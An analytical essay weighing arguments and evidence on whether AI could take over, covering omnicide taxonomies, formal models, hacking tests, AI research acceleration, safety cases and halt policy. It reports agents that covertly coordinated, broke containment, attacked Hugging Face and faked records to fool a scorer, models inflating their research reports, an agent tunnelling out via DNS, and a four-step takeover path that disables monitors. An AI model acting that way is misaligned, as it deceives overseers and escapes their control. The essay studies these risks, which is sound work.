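Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" They call the killing of all or almost all humans "omnicide", and classify every AI-related case by who, if anyone, intended the killing. The categories, in order, are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. A case that fits more than one category goes into the first that applies.

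Critch and Tsimerman describe these five categories as exhaustive, which they can do because the categories don't specify a method. Within the categories, they tell stories that do. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, and landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops. Most people starve, though nobody set out to kill them. In the institutional case, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its employees, hoping to bargain with it.

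A critic could refute either story without ruling out every route in its category. If governments could reliably detect the company's pathogen, for example, an institution might still kill everyone by some other means. The pathogen would also fall into a different category if an individual or an AI released it. Sorting by intent therefore covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, but does not show how many would work.

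RAND sorted its cases by method, so its researchers could test each with physical calculations. But they could not know that they had covered every method, and their three cases did not include the loss of farmland to solar panels. An assessor can complete a list of methods by adding an "other" category, but cannot examine what belongs in it.

Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must prevent all five kinds of omnicide to survive. This is true by definition, as they acknowledge, and would be true even if all five were extremely unlikely. Their list is also narrower than the question of takeover. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, and an AI that took control and kept people alive would fit none of the five categories.

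## What models, tests and incidents can show about single steps

A mathematical model might cover many routes to takeover at once and still show which would work, something neither a story nor a set of categories can do. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked in *Extinction Risks from AI* what such a model would have to contain, and concluded that it might be too complicated to solve. In that case, current scientific methods could not reveal the danger even if it were real.

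In their example, Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and the Moon will move before the rocket can get there. A model for testing Bob's argument has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time, so a model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose. The model doesn't have to predict the actual flight, which might take mathematics that nobody has invented. A model with all three features may still be useless, for example if it leaves out the Moon's diameter. Even if Bob's argument turned out to be wrong, the rocket might miss for some other reason.

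Kovarik and his co-authors then apply this method to a hypothesis about AI, that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" will cause human extinction. They take no side on whether it is true. The argument they examine for it has four premises:

- A1: People cannot specify their values perfectly.
- A2: An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources.
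- A3: Taken far enough, this would kill everyone.
- A4: Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful AI.

To explain the last premise, they imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it (A4.1), build a helper or copy itself to a nearby computer (A4.2), rub out the chalk (A4.3), or do something that nobody had thought of (A4.4). The whole argument has the form

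A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", like the gates in a fault tree. The part in brackets concerns whether an AI would succeed. It is a short outcome argument with four kinds of route attached.

Each premise imposes a condition on any model that could test it, and two more conditions apply whatever the argument is.

| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
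|---|---|
| Human concepts such as harm, built from simpler parts | A game with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the AI can take apart | A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects |
| An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst event is a crash |
| At least one of the four ways round restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
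| An attempt to be roughly accurate | Chess, used as a model of a medieval war |
| Enough simplicity for experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are | The real world |

Under the fifth condition, matches against Stockfish and Leela can only suggest ideas about a conflict with AI, because nobody designed chess to represent one.

The last condition conflicts with the others. Experts have solved one form of poker, but every feature that makes a game more realistic also makes it harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues devised examples to illustrate the other conditions, and none is simple enough to solve. They consider this a likely difficulty but do not prove that a suitable model is impossible.

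Researchers also cannot safely test the takeover hypothesis directly, because if it were true, the test would kill everyone. Even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, and the danger is a good reason not to do that just to learn the answer. But companies have been building more powerful AI for other reasons, and their tests and accidents have produced evidence.

Kovarik and his co-authors suggest dividing the problem into independent parts that simpler models could handle. But the parts of a takeover are probably not independent, because success at one step can make the next easier or harder. Anyone who uses evidence about a single step to judge the whole therefore has to ask whether success at that step would help or hinder the others.

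### Hacking

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiles the public evidence. It distinguishes two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it.

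The evidence is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding weaknesses. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so people may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a code library already checked unusually thoroughly, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

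A takeover would require an AI to carry out whole attacks, moving from one weakness to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute tests this ability on simulated networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the reporter Tom Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

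Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, so sceptics can no longer argue, as they could in 2023, that a language model only repeats what people have already written when it comes to hacking. But the model still cannot reach unconnected machines, and its first users were defenders.

Successful hacking would make several later steps easier, because an AI could use it to obtain passwords, money and computers to run on. But it can also make the next attack harder, since owners fix a flaw once they know someone has used it. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly defenders notice attacks and fix the flaws. Epoch AI expects that if models capable of such hacking became widely available, people would have to fix software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

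### Agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could build exploits. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

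The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test's design. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Most of the agents' joint work, including the attack, seems to have been an effort to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

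The agents also organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of thirty agents the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained faked entries, though the fakes they saw were all small.

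The agents got around their containment by a route its designers had not foreseen, which is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that running AI systems separately is enough to keep them apart. Their cooperation also weakens the objection that many copies of an AI would get in one another's way. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies depends on the copies working together, and here more than a thousand agents did so for days without being asked.

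Other sceptical claims still hold. The agents were trying to pass the test and showed no sign of seeking control over anything beyond it. They left an enormous written record. Their activity also fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not describe any agent keeping itself running after OpenAI tried to stop it. A takeover would require AIs to survive determined opposition for much longer.

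The defenders also used AI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the attack through a monitoring system based on language models, then used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. This supports the point that people, unlike chess players, can use AI against AI. But the METR investigators also had too much material to read themselves, and they relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had included in the tests. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes them admitting that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them, although they noticed no case of this.

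One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal essay. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents that altered a test or opened a file of answers. She described how a takeover might follow:

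1. Agents set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into it and disable the systems meant to detect it.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control the company and the development of future models.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, which lets the agents seize power by force.

Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. A commenter replied with a list of ways AIs might win, including nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological or nuclear weapons, and doubted that most would be available that soon. Another reader pointed out that her six-month estimate applied only to the first step.

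In Cotra's sequence, each success makes the next one likelier, because agents that control the monitoring can hide their later actions. The July incident makes the first two steps more believable, since the agents did conceal some of their actions, but it provides almost no evidence about the fourth. Her 50 percent describes progress along a path, not a probability, and that progress is hard to judge when nobody knows how much of the path remains. Early failures can also make later steps less likely, since a company that discovers such an operation can close the gaps that allowed it. Cotra worries that later agents will hide better, so people may never get another warning as clear as this one.

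### AI that improves AI

An AI that could do AI research might help produce a much more capable AI, which would be better at most of the other steps. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could do such research from beginning to end. They asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a new training technique, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently invented and that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

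Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their work look newer and more useful than it was. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably memorised the human paper, did better but still didn't match the human technique. The test compared the models with only one human technique, so the 15 percent figure might be quite different for another.

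*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It objects that most tests of AI research use tasks whose success is easy to check, which is often not true of real research.

A month later METR published a finding that seems to point the other way. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

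Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The two findings are compatible because Owen and Bye asked whether AI can do a whole research project alone, whereas METR measured a company in which people still choose many of the projects and AI does much of the work. Later tests are consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design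 new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study of Anthropic, used a simple model to work out how much AI must be helping researchers there. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she divides progress into growth in computing power and growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Call these rates c and a. If total progress doubles while computing power keeps growing as before, the new rate of algorithmic progress, a′, has to satisfy c + a′ = 2(c + a), so that

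a′/a = 2 + c/a.

If the two contributed equally before, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Because of the uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so a speed-up of x requires x² times as much labour. That gives four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

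The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, a threefold speed-up would require only about five times as much labour (3 to the power of 1.5). Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold benefit from AI, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent this, though he says one may appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible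 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Collier complained that the story of Sable needs a sudden leap in ability that its authors never defend. A doubled rate of progress makes rapid improvement easier to believe than it was when she wrote, though it is not a sudden leap. The evidence does much less to weaken the objection that intelligence is not the same as power, because it concerns research that people and AI can do on computers.

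This step has the widest influence on the others. A more capable AI would probably be better at hacking, deception and planning, though the same progress gives defenders better tools.

### Biological know-how

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that words can convey much more of what a determined person needs to make a biological weapon than safety assessments have assumed. Many people have doubted that AI could help someone make such a weapon, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. As a counterexample, Brent and McKelvey cite an extremist in Norway who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb.

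They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. The models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the finding may understate current models' ability to give such guidance. But developers have also added safeguards, so the public may get less help from current models than the finding suggests.

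The study therefore weakens the claim that a language model cannot supply the missing knowledge. But Brent and McKelvey assessed conversations, so their study does not show that a beginner could follow accurate instructions in a laboratory. It also does not show that a disease could kill everyone, a question RAND's study of extinction had left open a few months earlier. Brent and McKelvey are concerned with a person who wants a weapon and has an AI to help. An AI acting for itself would first have to find such a person or deceive someone into doing the work.

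Success at this step could make later ones harder, because a severe pandemic would kill people the AI might still need to keep it running. An AI that still needed them might do better to threaten a release than to carry it out.

### Whether governments could respond

The argument that people can always switch a dangerous AI off depends on what officials would do in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND explored this question in 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former American officials, and most of the others were analysts. In each two-hour exercise, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

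The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

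The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not do all of these at once, but they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

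They also judged the American government to have little ability to shut down the affected systems, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad. They wanted a plan for finding and disabling compromised machines, but said the country had neither a plan nor the means to carry it out. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread as far as the one in the exercise.

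Smith and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that people could simply turn a rogue AI off, at least once it has spread. But their scenario assumes the AI's early success, so the exercises can't show that an AI would get that far. The players also discussed their responses for only two hours, under time pressure and without preparation. A real government might do worse than the discussion suggests, or it might improvise better. Companies might also stop an attack before it reached the president's advisers. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion into its own systems.

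An AI that hid its identity would gain time. If it also made the United States suspect China, the American response might destroy the cooperation that both countries needed to contain the AI. Concealment would then make the later steps considerably more likely to succeed. Governments can reduce this weakness beforehand by getting better at tracing attacks and by agreeing on how to communicate during one.

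### What would change forecasters' minds

Before most of this evidence existed, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out what evidence would bring the two sides closer to agreement. For its 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited eleven experts who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants discussed one another's arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most.

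At the end of the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation, so a takeover that left most people alive and the economy working would not count.

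One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if there were such a finding, and the concerned group would become less worried if there were none. The institute expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

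Bayes' rule shows why a single observation achieves so little. In odds, 0.12 percent is about 0.0012 to 1 and 20 percent is 0.25 to 1. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence that was

0.25 / 0.0012 ≈ 208

times as likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. A discovery that AI can hack well is nowhere near that strong, because we would expect to see it in many futures that turn out safely. Four separate discoveries, each about 3.8 times as likely before a catastrophe, would be enough together (3.8⁴ ≈ 208). But if hacking, cooperation and research ability all improve because models are getting better in general, discoveries about them are partly the same discovery.

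Events since 2024 have come closer to meeting the forecasters' test but have not met it. In the July incident, agents evaded the barriers between them, broke into another company's systems and tampered with some records. METR's investigators do not describe agents that copied themselves elsewhere, paid for their own computers and resisted being switched off. The forecasting question stays open until 2030.

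The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than those considered for 2100, which explains part of the change, but the groups also disagreed about how soon serious harm could come. METR's estimate that one company has doubled its pace is therefore directly relevant to their dispute, although it does not show whether the resulting AI could defeat anyone.

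## Which standard of proof suits which decision

A security chief, a company director and a forecaster might all ask whether an AI could take over, but they need different answers. The security chief has to decide what to protect, the director whether to build or release a system, and the forecaster has to estimate the probability of a takeover.

### Choosing what to protect

Defenders need arguments that name practical steps, because a general warning that a superintelligence would win doesn't help them choose between safeguards. If someone points out that an AI might order dangerous DNA by post, governments know to regulate the companies that make it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI supports a Californian bill that would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. Screening would hinder anyone who needed a made-to-order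 pathogen, whether an AI or a terrorist, so even people who think takeover is impossible have reason to want it.

A defender with a limited budget should start with steps that many routes share. Suppose eight of ten routes require the AI to run on computers outside its developer's control, and three require a laboratory. Guarding the model's weights would obstruct eight routes, while guarding laboratories would obstruct only three. But the defender should also consider how good the remaining routes are, because an AI that loses eight can still take the better of the other two. If that route is nearly as good as the ones it lost, the defender has gained little.

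The list doesn't have to be complete for this purpose. A bank with a stronger vault door is harder to rob even if its managers never thought of tunnels. Gaps in the list become dangerous when someone treats it as evidence that little risk remains.

### Deciding whether to build or release

Because nobody can undo a takeover, a director deciding whether to release an AI system needs some assurance about routes that nobody has listed. Even if she blocks ten known routes, the system may use an eleventh.

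She can try to show that a weak system lacks an ability every route to takeover would need. A model that loses track of any plan after an hour cannot carry out one that takes a month. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may simply teach models to game tests of alignment. The argument also stops holding as models improve, and it can't cover a superintelligence.

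The strongest assurance would be a bound, an argument that rules out a whole class of routes to takeover by showing that all of them would have to break the same limit. Physicists produced a famous bound for a different global catastrophe.

### The bound on burning the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller's colleague Hans Bethe never believed this and found unjustified assumptions in his calculations. Further work reassured the physicists, who tested the first bomb in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946.

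They didn't need to list the ways a fire might start. However it starts, it can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mostly through radiation from hot electrons. The physicists therefore calculated

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained.

A fire can sustain itself only if this ratio is below 1. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their finding that losses always exceeded gains, even with "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts. The ratio fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Even there, fusion would supply only about 63 percent of the energy needed to sustain the fire.

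No bomb then under consideration could have produced such a temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' estimate that reaching it would require a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and that at this size the electrons would lose further energy to light. Separately, in a 1940s article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (2020) pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions there would be less frequent.

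A factor of 1.6 is still a thin margin for a calculation about nuclear reactions. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. An error of the same size, a factor of 2.5, in the energy gained from nitrogen would have exceeded the margin at its thinnest point. The extravagant assumptions made such an error unlikely, and real bombs never came near that point. But the three physicists recognised that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called further work "highly desirable".

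Nobody knows of a comparable bound on takeover. Every fire needs energy, so one ratio covers all fires, but an AI might gain control through money, hacking, threats or people's willingness to hand it over. These routes share no measurable quantity that has to pass a known threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki's gap between capability and control resembles a safety factor, but it has no units. The physicists could also draw on measurements of nuclei and the behaviour of stars, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence.

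Physics limits what an AI could do, since it needs computers and electricity and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead. Those limits rule out some plans but leave many others open. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI might start improving itself very quickly. Without such a bound, nobody can dismiss takeover the way physicists dismissed the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, though this doesn't make takeover likely.

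### Safety cases

If there is no bound, a director can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

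OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the defences on which a safety case for its models would rest. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises how they change from stage to stage:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
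| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

Some of these defences target specific dangers. OpenAI, for example, uses filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tests whether a model slips past security restrictions. Other defences don't require anyone to predict the danger. The company trains its most advanced models with no internet connection, and a central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the model is doing. That would stop even a plan nobody had imagined, provided the model was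 still running on OpenAI's computers and someone gave the order in time.

The last condition matters because a 35-second switch achieves little if people take hours to decide to use it, as an incident on 20 September shows. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

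A safety case therefore mostly follows the step-by-step method, with some general safeguards against routes it doesn't list. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed only part of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. But safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with a finished model. That is weak evidence about unlisted routes, since tests usually check for failures that somebody has already imagined.

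OpenAI's guidelines try to correct for this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, explains that a member of another team must write a dissenting report looking for gaps in the safety case, and that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. The dissenter may well find a missing hazard, but her list will be incomplete too. The reviewers also work for the company whose product they are judging. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove, and wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

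### Who has to prove what

Sceptics often say that extinction by software would be unprecedented, so anyone who predicts it should show how it would happen. Without that rule, people could block any new technology by warning of harms too strange to describe.

A claim can be well supported before anyone knows the mechanism, though. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, and he cited matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists rejected the idea, partly because he couldn't name a force strong enough to move continents. He was right about the drift, and geologists accepted it in the 1960s. People who predict an AI takeover without a mechanism can't cite similar traces, because the takeover hasn't happened.

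The opposing rule is that whoever builds a dangerous system must show it is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson left OpenAI and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI accepts part of this rule. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work.

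Both rules can hold at once, because one applies to assertions and the other to actions. Someone who says that takeover is likely should support that claim, and a company that exposes everyone else to a risk should justify doing so, even if nobody has shown that harm will follow. A drug company, for example, can't sell an untested pill just because its critics haven't explained how the pill would poison anyone.

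Nobody could prove that even a spreadsheet program is harmless in every conceivable use, so there has to be a rule for when a developer must show that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. On 30 November the company proposed that developers share such thresholds, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that it specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* urges companies to publish their criteria before they judge a model. That is reasonable, because a company that has already seen the results could choose criteria that its model meets.

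Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, nearly 9,000 times Compton's limit. Anyone who accepted both the limit and the estimate would have to oppose building a superintelligence until the risk was far lower.

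### Putting a number on the danger

A forecaster needs a list of routes and also a judgement about what the list leaves out. Let L be the chance that at least one listed route would work, and U the chance that some unlisted route would work if none of the listed ones did. Then

P(a workable route exists) = L + (1 − L) × U.

Suppose careful study of the list gives L = 10 percent. The total is then 14.5 percent if U is 5 percent, and 55 percent if U is 50 percent. Two forecasters could agree about every route on the list and still give totals that differ almost fourfold because they disagree about U, which is what the outcome argument mainly bears on.

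Forecasters can do a little better than guessing U. OpenAI has its strongest models attack its own containment to find weaknesses. If tests like this produced 20 successful escapes and the engineers had listed the route beforehand in 15 of them, a quarter would have been surprises. That fraction would be a useful measure of the engineers' foresight, but only for escapes from that system by models of that strength. A more capable model would probably surprise them more often, and escaping from a laboratory is only one part of a takeover.

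### From arguments to policies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that institutions largely determine how much power a capable system gets. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommended resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They opposed confining AI to a few organisations, which they thought would create single points of failure. After the July attack on Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) objected that safety researchers assume "an endless list of risks" from rogue agents. Kapoor and Narayanan would identify specific risks and defend against each, starting with cyberattacks. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to spend more on controlling those agents.

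These proposals follow naturally from a step-by-step assessment. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had counted on a safeguard that companies had not fully put in place, and anyone who lists obstacles without checking them could make the same mistake.

Resilience can also help with failures nobody has listed. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson therefore expects frequent AI accidents and thinks that countries able to absorb them may gain more from AI than countries that merely develop it first. This argument applies to damage a country can survive. To help against a takeover, resilience would have to work before the takeover succeeded,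 for instance by keeping people able to run an electricity grid by hand.

RAND's study of extinction supports a more specific policy, because governments can treat the requirements it listed as warning signs. Those signs follow directly from the study's method, but the team's rejection of a halt to AI does not. Michael Vermeer argued in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only for people who care little about its benefits, but the study examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and gases, so it can't show how large those benefits will be.

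In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who replied to Carlsmith) and Scher set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for a halt. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to stop frontier work until researchers have good reason to believe it can resume safely. They say the halt might last decades.

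The call for a halt rests on the outcome argument and on the premise that a superintelligence would probably turn against us. If a superintelligence would win by a route nobody can foresee, defences against particular routes cannot be enough, but a ban on building one would block every route. Enforcing a ban still requires practical steps, such as finding and monitoring the specialised chips that AI needs. Many of the about 400 research questions in Barnett and Scher's agenda concern steps of this kind.

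Halting AI development would delay its benefits, and the decision to halt can depend on how large those benefits are. Suppose a ten-year halt would reduce the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 82 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the halt would lead to 60 million more deaths over the decade, and if it would have prevented 15 percent, the figure would be 90 million. People who agreed on the chance of extinction could therefore disagree about the halt because they expected AI to improve medicine by different amounts. Someone who also cared about all the people who would never be born after an extinction would favour the halt in either case.

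When forecasts are this uncertain, Convergence Analysis recommends testing a policy against several plausible futures instead of planning for only one. Building an off switch does better on this test than an immediate halt, because governments could leave the switch unused if AI turned out to be manageable. But Barnett and Scher rate their own off-switch plan as carrying a medium risk of locking in a bad political order, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

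### Publishing the details

Detailed scenarios that help defenders may also help attackers, and some writers on AI risk give this as their reason for staying vague. The concern is most serious in biology. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave details out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice a few months later, and journals published both papers in 2012. Even specialists who had read the papers struggled to decide whether publication would do more harm than good.

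Keeping takeover plans secret might hinder malicious people, or weaker AIs that could learn a published plan from their training text. It makes less sense as a defence against a superintelligence, which could presumably work out anything its opponents had thought of.

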